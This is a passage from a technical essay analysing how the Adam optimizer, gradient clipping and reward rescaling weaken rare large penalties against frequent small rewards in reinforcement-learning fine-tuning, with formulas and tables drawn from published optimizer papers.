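This limit on the total movement is about 31.8 times the learning rate for β2 = 0.999 and 5.8 times for β2 = 0.95. It holds whatever the other gradients are, because they can only increase v. With R = 1,000, the weight moves in the direction that reduces the fault for 44 steps before the ordinary gradient turns it back. Under plain SGD, the same penalty would undo 1,000 ordinary steps.

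The sum has a finite limit only if β2 is greater than β1². *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (Patitucci and Mokhtari, 2026) derives the same condition from the case of one spike followed by constant gradients. If β2 is smaller, the spike decays faster in v than in m, and the later updates can grow with the size of the spike. Both common settings easily meet the condition, since β1 is 0.9 and its square is 0.81.

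Patitucci and Mokhtari treat this growth as a defect. They propose dividing each gradient by its typical size before adding it to the momentum, as an earlier optimizer called LaProp does. They show that in LaProp, the size of a gradient added to the momentum is at most 1/√(1 − β2). The momentum weights sum to one, so a single penalty can move a parameter by a total of at most 31.6 learning rates when β2 is 0.999, or 4.5 when it is 0.95. These limits are almost the same as in Adam. The new order makes training more stable, but a larger penalty still doesn't have a larger effect.

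### The slowdown afterwards

The penalty stays in v much longer than in m. With R = 1,000, √v jumps to 32 times its normal value for β2 = 0.999 and to 224 times for β2 = 0.95. The ordinary part of the update shrinks by the same factor. In the next step it is still only 1/32 or 1/218 of its normal size. The penalty's share of v then shrinks by the factor β2 per step, and it reaches g² after

ln[(1 − β2) · R²] / (−ln β2)

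steps. That is about 6,900 steps for β2 = 0.999 and 210 for β2 = 0.95. Even then, ordinary updates are only at 71 percent of their normal size. The recovery takes much longer than the nominal memory of 1,000 or 20 steps because the penalty's share starts so high. Every tenfold increase in the penalty adds another 4,600 or 90 steps.

One way to compare the slowdown with the push is to add up how much ordinary movement the weight loses while v recovers. The loss, in learning rates, is approximately

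(2/−ln β2) · ln[(1 + √(1 + (1 − β2) · R²))/2]

The table shows both effects of one isolated penalty, measured in multiples of the learning rate. The row for 19.5 corresponds to the penalty of 1,000 in the earlier batch of 512 answers.

| Severity ratio (R) | Push against the fault, β2 = 0.999 | Ordinary movement lost, β2 = 0.999 | Push against the fault, β2 = 0.95 | Ordinary movement lost, β2 = 0.95 |
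|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 48 | 4.9 | 21 |
| 19.5 | 16.6 | 167 | 5.5 | 40 |
| 100 | 30.3 | 1,540 | 5.8 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 31.7 | 5,580 | 5.8 | 185 |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8 | 19,300 | 5.8 | 454 |

In every row, the penalty reduces the weight's ordinary movement by more than it pushes the weight back. For R = 1,000 and β2 = 0.999, the lost movement is about 176 times the push. The push acts through m, where the penalty fades within a few dozen steps, and the push stops growing once R is well above 32. The penalty also slows ordinary movement through v, where it fades a hundred times more slowly, and this slowdown keeps growing with the logarithm of the penalty.

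A trainer could easily mistake the slowdown for successful deterrence. Over 10,000 steps without a penalty, the weight moves 10,000 learning rates toward the fault. One penalty with R = 1,000 reduces this to about 9,000 ordinary steps under SGD, and to about 4,400 learning rates under Adam with β2 = 0.999. Nearly all of the difference arises because Adam has almost stopped the weight from moving. The weight also contributes to other skills, and Adam slows its progress on those too. If the trainer runs another 5,580 steps to make up the lost progress, the weight also makes up its lost movement toward the fault, except for the setback of 32 learning rates.

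The slowdown varies from weight to weight because Adam keeps a separate v for each. It is strongest for the weights whose gradients from the penalty are largest relative to their usual gradients.

A lower β2 shortens the slowdown but also weakens the push. Lowering it from 0.999 to 0.95 at R = 1,000 cuts the lost movement by a factor of 30 and the push by a factor of 5. *Adapt or Forget* (2026) finds more generally that a higher β2 in Adam makes the second moment steadier but prolongs the effect of past disturbances.

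Assuming a constant gradient overstates how much Adam usually weakens penalties. Real gradients vary from step to step, and this noise raises v. Suppose the noise is ten times as large as the average gradient. An ordinary step then moves the weight by a tenth of a learning rate on average, and a penalty worth 1,000 average gradients is about 100 times √v. The row for R = 100 gives a push of about 30 learning rates, so the penalty offsets about 300 ordinary steps, compared with 32 under a constant gradient. With β2 = 0.95, it offsets about 58 ordinary steps instead of 6.

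Measurements by Zhou and colleagues suggest that noise on this scale is common. They studied language models in pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, using the same decay rate for both of Adam's averages. The results stayed close to a reference distribution that implies a median update of about 0.11 times the learning rate when the decay rate is 0.95.

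In the earlier example (g = 0.3 and c = 1), leaving norm clipping on reduces the severity ratio of the whole gradient to 3.3, so the penalty never comes close to Adam's limit of 31.8 learning rates.

### When large gradients continue

Adam responds very differently if the gradient becomes large and stays large. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, analyze this case because the objective in reinforcement learning often changes abruptly, for instance when PPO collects a new batch of data. In their model the gradient is g for a long time and then jumps to k · g for good. At the nth step after the jump, the update in learning rates is

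[β1ⁿ + k(1 − β1ⁿ)] / √(β2ⁿ + k²(1 − β2ⁿ))

For a lasting change in the gradient with very large k and the default settings, the first update is again 3.16 learning rates. The updates then grow to about 6.6 learning rates at the twelfth step, because m adapts to the new gradients faster than v does, and return to 1 over the next few thousand steps. Adam therefore exaggerates the change for a while. A single penalty produces only the first of these large updates, followed by progressively smaller ones.

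To prevent the overshoot, Ellis and colleagues propose Adam-Rel, a variant that resets the step count in the bias corrections to zero whenever the objective changes but keeps m and v. This multiplies the first update after the change by 0.32, so even an enormous jump in the gradient produces a step of only one learning rate. The factor falls to about 0.15 by the sixteenth step. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) uses the same kind of reset for weights that a sparse network has removed and later restored.

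Adam-Rel scales m/√v as a whole, so within any one update it shrinks the penalty and the ordinary gradients by the same factor and leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

Ellis and colleagues tested Adam-Rel on Atari games. With DQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the value of each possible action, Adam-Rel scored 65.7 percent of human performance on a ten-game benchmark, compared with 28.8 percent for standard Adam. Resetting m and v as well lowered the score to 23.5 percent. With PPO, Adam-Rel beat standard Adam in 33 of 55 games.

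These results provide little evidence about huge gradients, though. When Ellis and colleagues trained PPO on the game Craftax, gradient norms rose after each change of objective by about 29 percent with Adam and 45 percent with Adam-Rel, far less than the jumps of up to a thousandfold in their model. They suggest that Adam-Rel may also help by gradually reducing the learning rate within each batch. They also tuned the methods separately for the Atari comparison with PPO, so Adam-Rel had a learning rate eight times higher and a clipping threshold of 5 instead of 0.5.

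Ellis and colleagues also mention that reinforcement learning code often sets ε to 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁸. This can matter a great deal for weights with small gradients. If a weight has an ordinary gradient of 10⁻⁷, a penalty gradient of 10⁻⁴ and β2 = 0.999, this ε is larger than √v both before and after the penalty, so the denominator grows by only about 30 percent. The penalty then offsets about 770 ordinary steps, close to the 1,000 it would offset under SGD. With larger gradients, ε has little influence and the earlier limits apply.

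### Spikes in language-model training

Isolated gradients about 1,000 times the normal size occur in practice. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for gradient spikes during the first 1,000 steps of pre-training language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They defined a spike as a gradient entry more than 50 times its average size over the run. Spikes appeared in all types of layers and in both model families they tested, and the largest reached about 1,000 times the typical gradient. Setting the spikes to zero in a 60-million-parameter model made it better at predicting text.

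They also simulated how long a spike stays in Adam's averages. The ordinary gradients had a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1, and one gradient of 10 arrived at step 30. The first moment, m, took about 50 steps to recover, while the effect on the second moment, v, lasted beyond the end of the 200-step simulation. This agrees with the arithmetic. The spike adds 1 to m, and about 0.005 of that (0.9^50) remains after 50 steps. It also adds 0.1 to v, nearly doubling its long-run level of 0.11, and that increase takes almost 700 steps to halve. Huang and colleagues observed the same persistence when training a real model, especially in the second moment.

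The SPAM optimizer resets both of Adam's running averages to zero every 500 steps, then raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps. Between resets, it caps the size of each gradient entry at √(5,000 · v), or about 71 times √v, where v is Adam's running average of that entry's square. The paper evaluates the optimizer by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

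| Model size | Adam | Adam with norm clipping | SPAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 34.09 | 33.33 | 30.46 |
| 130 million | 24.91 | 24.88 | 23.36 |
| 350 million | 18.77 | 18.51 | 17.42 |
| 1 billion | 16.13 | 15.22 | 14.66 |

Shortening the interval between resets from 2,500 to 500 steps improved results, but shortening it further made them worse, as did omitting the gradual increase in the learning rate. In a separate test on weather data, Huang and colleagues corrupted a tenth of the input values. SPAM's advantage over Adam grew with the severity of the corruption, as we would expect if larger spikes cause longer slowdowns.

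SPAM would mainly shorten the slowdown that follows a rare penalty. A reset clears the penalty from v within 500 steps, but the push is largely complete after 44. The penalty would have less effect if it arrived just before a reset, which would erase most of its momentum, or just after one, when the learning rate is very low.

The limit on individual entries would also barely weaken the push. Without resets, and with the constant gradient and β2 = 0.999, it reduces a severity ratio of 1,000 to 71. The push falls only from 31.7 to 29.0 learning rates, while the lost movement falls from 5,580 to about 1,090. Adam already removes most of the penalty's size from the push, so the limit mostly shortens the slowdown.

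Huang and colleagues also compared limiting spikes with deleting them in SPAM. For the 60-million-parameter model, limiting them gave a perplexity of 30.46, slightly better than the 30.86 from deleting them. This suggests that the direction of a spike carries some useful information even in ordinary text training.

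## When does Adam let frequent small rewards outweigh a rare large penalty?

A single penalty pushes a weight back by at most 32 times the learning rate at β2 = 0.999, or 6 times at β2 = 0.95, but it slows the weight's ordinary movement for much longer than the push lasts. If penalties recur before this slowdown ends, the weight never returns to full speed. Its drift over many cycles then depends on how the interval N between penalties compares with the memory of the second moment v. In the simplest case, an example by Reddi and colleagues, Adam ends at the worst allowed value.

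### A cycle of three steps

In that example, the gradient of C on every third step acts as the penalty and the gradient of −1 on the other steps acts as the ordinary gradient, so the severity ratio R equals C. Reddi and colleagues minimize a loss, so a positive gradient lowers the parameter x, which must stay between −1 and 1. With C = 10, SGD lowers x by 10 times the learning rate and raises it by twice the learning rate in every three-step cycle.

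Adam has no momentum here (β1 = 0), and β2 is 1/(1 + C²), or 1/101 for C = 10. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *AdaShift*, derive the value that v approaches after many cycles. At position i in a cycle of N steps it is

vᵢ = (1 − β2)/(1 − β2^N) · (C² − 1) · β2^(i−1) + 1

For C = 10 and N = 3, this gives the following updates.

| Position in the cycle | Gradient | Second moment (v) | Movement of x, in learning rates |
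|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 99.0 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.97 | +0.71 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.01 | +1.00 |

The large gradient raises v to 99, so Adam divides that gradient by almost its own size. One step later v has dropped to about 2, so each small gradient moves x a similar distance in the opposite direction. Over the cycle x rises by 0.7 times the learning rate, although the average gradient of +2.7 should lower it.

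The proof works for every C above 2. Reddi and colleagues chose β2 so that β2 · C² equals 1 − β2. On the step after the large gradient, what remains of C² in v is then no larger than the new gradient's own contribution. The large gradient moves x by at most 1/√(1 − β2) learning rates, and each small one moves it by at least 1/√(2(1 − β2)). Together the two small steps are at least 1.41 times as large as the big one, which is enough to outweigh it even as the learning rate shrinks over time. Every cycle ends with x back at +1 and adds at least 2C − 4 more loss than staying at −1 would. Increasing C doesn't prevent this, because β2 falls as C rises. At C = 1,000, x still rises by 0.7 learning rates per cycle.

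This example proves the paper's Theorem 1, that there is a convex problem (one without separate valleys to get stuck in) where Adam's average excess loss over the best fixed value never goes to zero. The example's β2 of 1/101 is far below the values used in practice, but Theorem 2 shows that for any fixed β1 and β2 with β1 < √β2, which includes all the common settings, there is some problem on which Adam fails. The proof uses a gradient of C once every C steps and −1 otherwise, so the gradients in a cycle add up to just +1. With β1 = 0.9, the proof's conditions first hold at a C of about 42,600 for β2 = 0.999 and about 480 for β2 = 0.95, but Adam can also fail at shorter intervals. Theorem 3 gives the same result when the large gradient arrives at random, with probability (1 + δ)/(C + 1) for a small δ. For any fixed ε, however large, there is also a problem on which Adam fails.

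Reddi and colleagues connect the example with failures that practitioners had already seen, in which a few batches produced large, informative gradients whose influence faded quickly from the running averages. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *AdaX*, question whether real training is so noisy that most gradients point the wrong way and only a rare large one points the right way. That pattern would be strange in ordinary training, but a trainer who audits one answer in a thousand and punishes severely creates it on purpose.

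### How severe the penalty must be

The same reasoning gives a break-even point for any interval. Assume that β1 = 0 and ε = 0, and that the penalty is large enough to make up nearly all of v. Let v₀ be v at the step where the penalty arrives. The penalty then moves the weight against the fault by R · g/√v₀ learning rates.

On each later step v shrinks by a factor of β2, so the next ordinary update is larger than the last by a factor of

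r = 1/√β2

The k-th ordinary gradient after the penalty moves the weight toward the fault by r^k · g/√v₀. There are N − 1 of them before the next penalty. Both sides contain g/√v₀, which cancels, and the penalty wins only if

R > r + r² + … + r^(N−1) = (r^N − r)/(r − 1)

If r were exactly 1, the sum would be N − 1, which is the threshold for SGD. The table shows the severity ratio that a penalty needs if it occurs at evenly spaced intervals.

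| Penalty interval (N) | SGD | Adam, β2 = 0.999 | Adam, β2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 19.1 | 24.8 |
| 100 | 99 | 102 | 461 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 1,300 | 5 trillion |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 295,000 | beyond any practical size |

In the three-step example, r is √(1 + C²), so the threshold is √(1 + C²) + 1 + C². This is larger than C for every C, which agrees with Theorem 1. For C = 10, the formula gives a threshold of 111. This is higher than necessary, because the ordinary gradients make up almost all of v by the third step. If β2 stays at 1/101 and v is computed exactly, a severity ratio of about 64 is enough. The large gradient of 10 is well below both figures. At the intervals and values of β2 in the table, the ordinary gradients contribute very little to v at break-even, and the formula is accurate to within a few percent.

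Momentum lowers the threshold slightly. It spreads the penalty over the next ten or so steps, when v has already begun to shrink. For long intervals, β1 = 0.9 reduces the requirement by about half a percent at β2 = 0.999 and by 23 percent at β2 = 0.95. (Zhou and colleagues print a critical condition that includes momentum, but for β1 = 0 it gives the reciprocal of the correct value, which no positive C can satisfy.)

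Norm clipping, which limits R to 3.3 in the earlier example, puts most of these severities out of reach.

### Common scaling and selective damping

When several penalties fall within Adam's memory, v hardly changes between them. Suppose a penalty with a severity ratio of 19.5 arrives every 20 steps, as in the batch of 512 answers with a penalty of 1,000. At β2 = 0.999, v settles near 20 times g² and varies by only 2 percent over the cycle, so Adam divides the penalty and the ordinary gradients by nearly the same number, about 4.5 times g. This common scaling makes the weight move 4.5 times more slowly than it would without penalties, but keeps the balance between penalty and gain the same as under SGD.

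When penalties are 10,000 steps apart, v falls by a factor of about 22,000 between them. Adam divides the penalty by the largest √v in the cycle, and divides the last ordinary gradient before the next penalty by a √v about 150 times smaller. This selective damping shifts the balance toward frequent gradients.

The change from one to the other is gradual. When the interval between penalties equals the memory of the second moment (1,000 steps at β2 = 0.999, or 20 at β2 = 0.95), a penalty must be about 30 percent more severe than under SGD to outweigh the small rewards. At twice the memory it must be about 70 percent more severe, and at ten times the memory about 30 times as severe. Beyond that, every 4,600 steps at β2 = 0.999, or 90 steps at β2 = 0.95, multiplies the required severity by ten.

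Once the push from a penalty reaches its ceiling, a larger penalty helps only by slowing the weight's ordinary steps for longer. Each tenfold increase in the penalty extends this slowdown by the same number of steps, so the penalty needed to outweigh the small rewards grows exponentially with the interval between penalties.

When a penalty outweighs the small rewards in this way, the fault stops growing mainly because the weight almost stops moving. At β2 = 0.999 with 10,000 steps between penalties, a penalty with a severity ratio of 295,000 pushes the weight back by 32 learning rates. The 9,999 ordinary steps move it forward by the same amount, instead of the 9,999 learning rates they would otherwise cover. At β2 = 0.95 and an interval of 100, the weight moves 4.5 learning rates in each direction.

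Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to a correlation between v and the current gradient. They calculate a gradient's effective step size by adding up everything it contributes to a weight over all later steps and dividing by the gradient's size. In the repeating example, the large gradient has the smallest effective step size in the cycle. In a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits, they found an average correlation of 0.44 between a weight's squared gradient and its v in the same step. Gradients from different steps were almost uncorrelated, so this correlation comes mainly from v containing the current gradient. It usually does little harm in ordinary training because the large gradients don't all point the same way.

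### Penalties that arrive at random

Real audits don't come at regular intervals, and irregular timing makes selective damping worse. If each step contains a penalty with probability q, a gap lasts for at least k ordinary steps with probability (1 − q)^k. Averaging the sum over all gap lengths gives the condition

R > (1 − q)r / (1 − (1 − q)r)

For β2 = 0.999 and an average interval of 1,000 steps, the required severity ratio rises from 1,300 to about 2,000. For β2 = 0.95 and an average interval of 20 steps, it rises from 25 to 38. Long gaps cause the increase because the ordinary updates grow exponentially during a gap, so they add up to more over one gap of twice the usual length than over two short ones.

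The right-hand side grows without limit as (1 − q)r approaches 1, which happens when the average interval between penalties is about twice the memory, or 2,000 steps at β2 = 0.999 and 40 at β2 = 0.95. For rarer penalties, the formula gives no severity that would be enough to outweigh the rewards. In practice a severe enough penalty still would, because ordinary gradients keep v from falling too far, which limits the size of the updates in a long gap. However, the required severity can be very large. At β2 = 0.95 with one step in 100 containing a penalty, the same model gives a severity ratio of roughly 40,000, compared with 461 for evenly spaced penalties and 99 for SGD.

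Published tests on artificial problems agree with both formulas. Reddi and colleagues ran Adam with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99 on a gradient that was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise. The severity ratio is 101, just above the 100 needed for the penalty to outweigh the rewards under SGD. Under Adam, the formula for regular intervals puts that threshold at 130, or about 124 with momentum. Adam ended at +1, the worst value. It ended there again when the large gradient arrived at random with probability 0.01, for which the formula without momentum gives a threshold of almost 200.

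Zhou and colleagues tested a closer case, with a gradient of 101 in a random 1 percent of steps and −1 in the rest. At β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.999, the severity ratio of 101 lies between the thresholds of 99 for SGD and 104 for Adam. Adam moved the parameter in the wrong direction, as the formula predicts. Raising β1 to 0.9 didn't correct the direction, but a sufficiently large β1 together with a large β2 did. With β1 close to 1, the momentum approaches the average gradient over the whole cycle, which points in the right direction.

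In all these tests the large gradient outweighs the small ones by only 1 or 2 percent under SGD, so even slight damping reverses the result. With an average interval of 100 steps and β2 = 0.999, a trainer could restore the balance by making the penalty 5 percent larger. Selective damping becomes a serious obstacle only when the interval is at least about as long as the memory of v.

### What gradient noise changes

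The analysis so far assumed a constant ordinary gradient, which lets v shrink for a long time after each penalty. Noise in the gradient stops v from shrinking as far. If the noise is ten times as large as the average gradient g, the ordinary steps alone keep v at about 101g². A penalty dominates v only if (1 − β2) times the square of its gradient exceeds that level. Its gradient must therefore be more than about 32 times the noise at β2 = 0.999, or 4.5 times at β2 = 0.95. Smaller penalties barely change v, so Adam scales them by about the same factor as the ordinary gradients.

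At β2 = 0.95, noise of this size lowers the required penalty from 25 to 20 when penalties are evenly spaced 20 steps apart, which is almost the SGD threshold of 19. At longer intervals the required penalty stays far above the SGD threshold, falling from 461 to about 350 at 100 steps and from 5,800 to about 4,700 at 196. It still grows exponentially with the interval there, because a penalty large enough to outweigh hundreds of ordinary steps is also much larger than the noise.

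Noise helps more when penalties arrive at random, because it limits the very large updates that occur during long gaps between penalties. With one penalty in 100 steps on average and β2 = 0.95, noise reduces the penalty needed to outweigh the rewards from roughly 40,000 to roughly 1,000, which is still ten times what SGD needs. With β2 = 0.999 and a penalty at regular intervals of 1,000 steps, noise makes almost no difference, because the penalty needed without noise is only 30 percent above the SGD threshold.

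These calculations treat gradient noise as a constant addition to v, but real noise fluctuates and differs between weights. The calculations therefore show only the direction and rough size of the effect. To know how strong it is in a particular run, trainers would have to measure that run's noise.

### Choosing β2 after the problem is known

Adam trains most large language models without such failures, even though Theorem 2 seems to apply to every setting of Adam in use. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022), a conference paper, addresses this most directly by proving that Adam converges when β2 is large. The extended version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), has a simpler proof and also covers batches drawn independently at random.

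Their argument turns on the order of choices. Reddi and colleagues fix β1 and β2 first and then construct a problem on which that pair fails, with a longer cycle for a larger β2. A practitioner has the problem first and chooses β1 and β2 afterwards. For a dataset divided into a fixed number n of batches, Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam converges if β1 < √β2 and

β2 ≥ 1 − O((1 − β1ⁿ)/n⁵)

where O(…) stands for the expression in brackets times a constant that depends on the problem. The proof rests on the slow change of v when β2 is large. Adam then divides every gradient by nearly the same number, which is common scaling, and the average update points along the average gradient. Unlike many earlier proofs, theirs doesn't assume in advance that the gradients stay bounded.

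They also prove that Adam can diverge when β2 is small. On a problem similar to the three-step example, but without limits on x, the parameter and its gradient grow to infinity. One version has 20 batches, one with a gradient of 20 and nineteen with a gradient of −1. If the large gradient arrives at regular intervals and Adam runs without momentum, the break-even formula gives a minimum β2 of 0.99. As n increases, more settings fail, until all of them do, which reproduces the result of Reddi and colleagues.

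To see whether such a boundary exists in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. They tried 2,500 combinations of β1 and β2, using 50 values of each from 0 to 0.98. With a large β2, the training error was small for almost every β1. In one region where both values were small, the error was 1.4 times larger. The data contained no rare penalties, and the failures were mild compared with those in the artificial examples. These results support the claim that a large β2 is safe for ordinary data, but they don't show how large it must be when one batch in a thousand outweighs all the others.

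For a dataset of fixed size, smaller batches increase n and so raise the threshold for β2. Zhang and colleagues confirm this trend on MNIST. They also reproduce another group's tuning results for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, where the best β2 was 0.999 for a batch size of 64 and 0.95 for batch sizes of 2,048 and above.

Rare penalties follow the same pattern. In the earlier example with batches of 64 answers, a penalty arrives every 157 steps with a severity ratio of 156, which is just enough to offset the small rewards under SGD. Under Adam with β2 = 0.999 and penalties at regular intervals, the ratio would have to be 162, so the penalty is only slightly too small. With β2 = 0.95, the ratio would have to be about 2,100.

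### What convergence promises for a rare penalty

For a fixed pattern of penalties, the result means that some β2 below 1 lets Adam follow the average gradient, but it doesn't establish that 0.999 is high enough. The n⁵ condition is sufficient, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim it is tight. Taken literally, it requires about 32 times as much memory whenever n doubles. The break-even formula requires less memory because it covers only one weight with constant gradients. A memory of five times the interval between penalties keeps the required severity within 5 percent of the SGD threshold for regular penalties and within about 11 percent for random ones.

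Taniguchi, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *ADOPT*, find a similar dependence for RMSprop, which is essentially Adam without momentum. Their bound on the remaining gradient contains a term that longer training doesn't remove. With a small learning rate, this term is roughly proportional to

G² · √(1 − β2)

where G² is an upper limit on the average squared gradient. The term shrinks as β2 approaches 1, but the trainer can't observe in advance the quantities that determine how close is close enough. Rare penalties increase G². A penalty worth N ordinary gradients every N steps raises the average squared gradient to about N times g², so the bound stays constant only if the memory grows with N². As an upper bound, it may exaggerate what a real run needs.

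Adam's convergence guarantee is also weaker when gradients from different batches conflict. Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam reaches a point where the average gradient is zero if every batch has a zero gradient at the solution. Otherwise, they prove only that it gets near such a point. In a simple experiment, they observe that a gap remains even with a shrinking learning rate. The gap narrows as β2 approaches 1. Only the weaker guarantee applies when a penalty nearly balances the gain from a fault.

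The assumption of a fixed problem is the hardest one to meet in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues analyze a fixed set of batches that the optimizer goes through repeatedly. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers at every step, and penalties become rarer as it commits the fault less often. The trainer chooses β2 at the start, but rarer penalties require a larger β2. This is closer to Theorem 2, where the problem is chosen after β2, than to the reply, where the problem is fixed first.

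Suppose the trainer doubles the penalty to 2,000 in the batch of 512, with an audit rate of 0.001. The severity ratio is then about twice the average interval between penalties, however common the fault is, so under SGD the fault would keep declining. Under Adam with β2 = 0.999, the formula for random penalties shows the penalty and the ordinary gradients balancing at an average interval of about 1,000 steps, when 0.2 percent of answers contain the fault. The fault stops declining there because the ordinary gradients outweigh the penalty at lower frequencies. With β2 = 0.95, the two balance at an interval of about 20 steps, so the penalty barely reduces the fault from its initial 10 percent.

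A real run would get further than this because its gradients are noisy. Most of the noise comes from answers without the fault, so it doesn't shrink as the fault becomes rarer, and it keeps v from falling as far between penalties. How much further the run gets depends on the size of the penalty gradient relative to the gradient noise in each weight.

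## Can rescaling the reward restore the penalty's weight?

Training programs normally clip the gradient before passing it to Adam, so both steps limit the effect of a large penalty. A trainer whose penalty has too little effect could raise the penalty, raise all rewards or shrink all rewards. The results differ because multiplying all rewards by the same factor affects clipping but hardly affects Adam.

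### Clipping followed by Adam

In the running example (g = 0.3 and c = 1), the clipped penalty that reaches Adam is 3.3 times the size of an ordinary gradient, even if it was a million times the size before clipping. At β2 = 0.999, it raises √v, the square root of the second moment, by only half a percent. At β2 = 0.95, √v rises by 23 percent and returns to normal within a few dozen steps. In total, the penalty pushes the weight back by 3.3 learning rates at β2 = 0.999 and by 2.9 at β2 = 0.95.

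Without clipping, a penalty with a severity ratio R of 1,000 would produce a push of 31.7 learning rates at β2 = 0.999 and 5.8 at β2 = 0.95. The slowdown would amount to 5,580 and 185 learning rates, respectively. Clipping removes nine-tenths of the push at β2 = 0.999 and half of it at β2 = 0.95. It also removes almost all of the slowdown, leaving about 5 and 4 learning rates.

Without clipping, evenly spaced penalties with R = 1,000 outweigh the ordinary steps between them when they are up to 1,000 steps apart under SGD, about 810 under Adam with β2 = 0.999, and 128 under Adam with β2 = 0.95. Once clipping takes effect, they can be at most 4 steps apart under all three. If penalties arrive at random and aren't clipped, the average interval under Adam with β2 = 0.999 can be at most about 670 steps. In the batch of 512 answers with the fault in a tenth of them, auditing one answer in 34,000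 would produce that interval. With clipping, the trainer has to audit about one in 200.

Clipping limits the penalty more than Adam does here. Adam starts to damp a penalty only when R is well above 1/√(1 − β2), which is 32 for β2 = 0.999 and 4.5 for β2 = 0.95, and the clipping threshold of 3.3 ordinary gradients is below both values. The trainer would have to raise c to about 30, or 100 ordinary gradients, before a penalty's effect came close to the maximum that Adam allows.

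These figures assume that the penalty is spread over the weights like the ordinary gradient. Suppose a model has a billion weights and its ordinary gradient is spread evenly, with entries of about 0.00001. If the clipped penalty affects only one weight in a thousand, its entries are about 0.001, which is 100 times the usual size for those weights. With β2 = 0.999, Adam then moves those weights by about 30 times the learning rate and updates them more slowly afterwards. A clipped penalty can therefore still strongly change the weights it affects if there are few of them, but those weights may not control the fault.

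### Raising or shrinking the rewards

Raising only the penalty has no effect once its gradient exceeds the clipping threshold c. Without clipping, raising it beyond about R = 100 would still do little except lengthen the slowdown.

Scaling up all rewards weakens the penalty further. If the trainer doubles every reward, the ordinary gradient grows to 0.6 while the penalty's clipped gradient stays at 1, only 1.7 times as large. If the trainer multiplies every reward by ten, clipping shortens the ordinary gradients to 1 as well, so the weight moves in whichever direction most steps push it.

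Shrinking all rewards can keep the penalty gradient from being clipped. With R = 1,000 the penalty gradient is 300, so dividing all rewards by 300 reduces it to 1, and clipping no longer changes it. The ordinary gradient also shrinks, to 0.001, so under clipped SGD the trainer would have to raise the learning rate 300-fold to keep the same pace. Adam's updates keep their size without any adjustment, but Adam itself still limits the penalty's effect.

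The table shows the longest workable interval between evenly spaced penalties that start at R = 1,000, with c = 1.

| Change to the rewards | Ordinary gradient after clipping | Penalty gradient after clipping | Longest interval, β2 = 0.999 | Longest interval, β2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Penalty × 10 | 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All × 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All × 10 | 1 | 1 | less than 2 | less than 2 |
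| All ÷ 10 | 0.03 | 1 | 34 | about 25 |
| All ÷ 100 | 0.003 | 1 | about 310 | about 90 |
| All ÷ 300 | 0.001 | 1 | about 810 | 128 |
| All ÷ 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.3 | about 810 | 128 |

If the optimizer ignores gradient scale, dividing all rewards by 300 has the same effect as multiplying the clipping threshold c by 300. It has the same drawback, because an accidental gradient spike 1,000 times the usual size, like those Huang and colleagues found in pre-training, would also pass through unclipped.

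Rescaling the reward also changes its weight relative to other terms in the training objective. GRPO's objective subtracts β · KL to keep the model close to a reference model, where KL measures the difference between the two models' output probabilities. If the trainer divides the rewards by 300 and leaves β alone, the KL term becomes 300 times as strong relative to the rewards, so the trainer has to shrink β too.

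### When ε controls the update

Adam's indifference to scale ends at the constant ε in the denominator. If the trainer divides all rewards by k, both running averages in the update shrink by k, and the update becomes

α · (m/k) / (√v/k + ε) = α · m / (√v + kε)

Dividing the rewards by k is therefore equivalent to multiplying ε by k. If kε is much larger than √v even on the step with the penalty, Adam's denominator is nearly constant, and the update is linear in the penalty, as it is under SGD with momentum.

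The next table shows how many full-speed ordinary steps one isolated penalty with R = 1,000 offsets without clipping. Under SGD, the penalty would offset 1,000 steps.

| kε divided by the ordinary gradient | Steps offset, β2 = 0.999 | Steps offset, β2 = 0.95 | Learning-rate increase that restores the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 6 | none |
| 10 | 265 | 60 | 11-fold |
| 100 | 770 | 370 | 101-fold |
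| 1,000 | 970 | 850 | 1,001-fold |

The last column shows the drawback of this change. Adam no longer corrects the size of the updates, so the trainer has to find a new learning rate, and a poor choice now matters as much as it does under SGD. A lower β2 also requires a larger ε, because the penalty raises √v more in the step where it occurs.

In the model with a billion weights, an entry of the ordinary gradient is about 0.00001, or 1,000 times the default ε of 10⁻⁸. To reach the row for 100, where ε is 100 times the gradient entry, the trainer would have to divide all rewards by 100,000 or, more simply, set ε to 0.001. Gradients differ greatly between weights, so no single scale or ε suits all of them. Weights with small gradients enter the linear range first, while those with large gradients still follow Adam's usual rule. If every weight is in the linear range, Adam no longer adapts the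 step size to each weight, which is the feature that led trainers to choose it over SGD.

### Can Adam do without clipping?

A trainer who shrinks the rewards or raises c in effect runs Adam without clipping. Adam already limits the effect of a huge gradient, and two theoretical papers examine whether it still needs clipping under heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme gradients are common. Both analyze how many steps T a run needs to keep its probability of failure to at most δ. This is more useful to a trainer than an average over many runs, because a large model is usually trained only once.

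Chezhegov, Klyukin and colleagues (2024), in *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed*, give a negative answer for Adam without clipping. They assume that the noisy gradients are correct on average and that

E‖noise‖^a ≤ σ^a, for some a between 1 and 2

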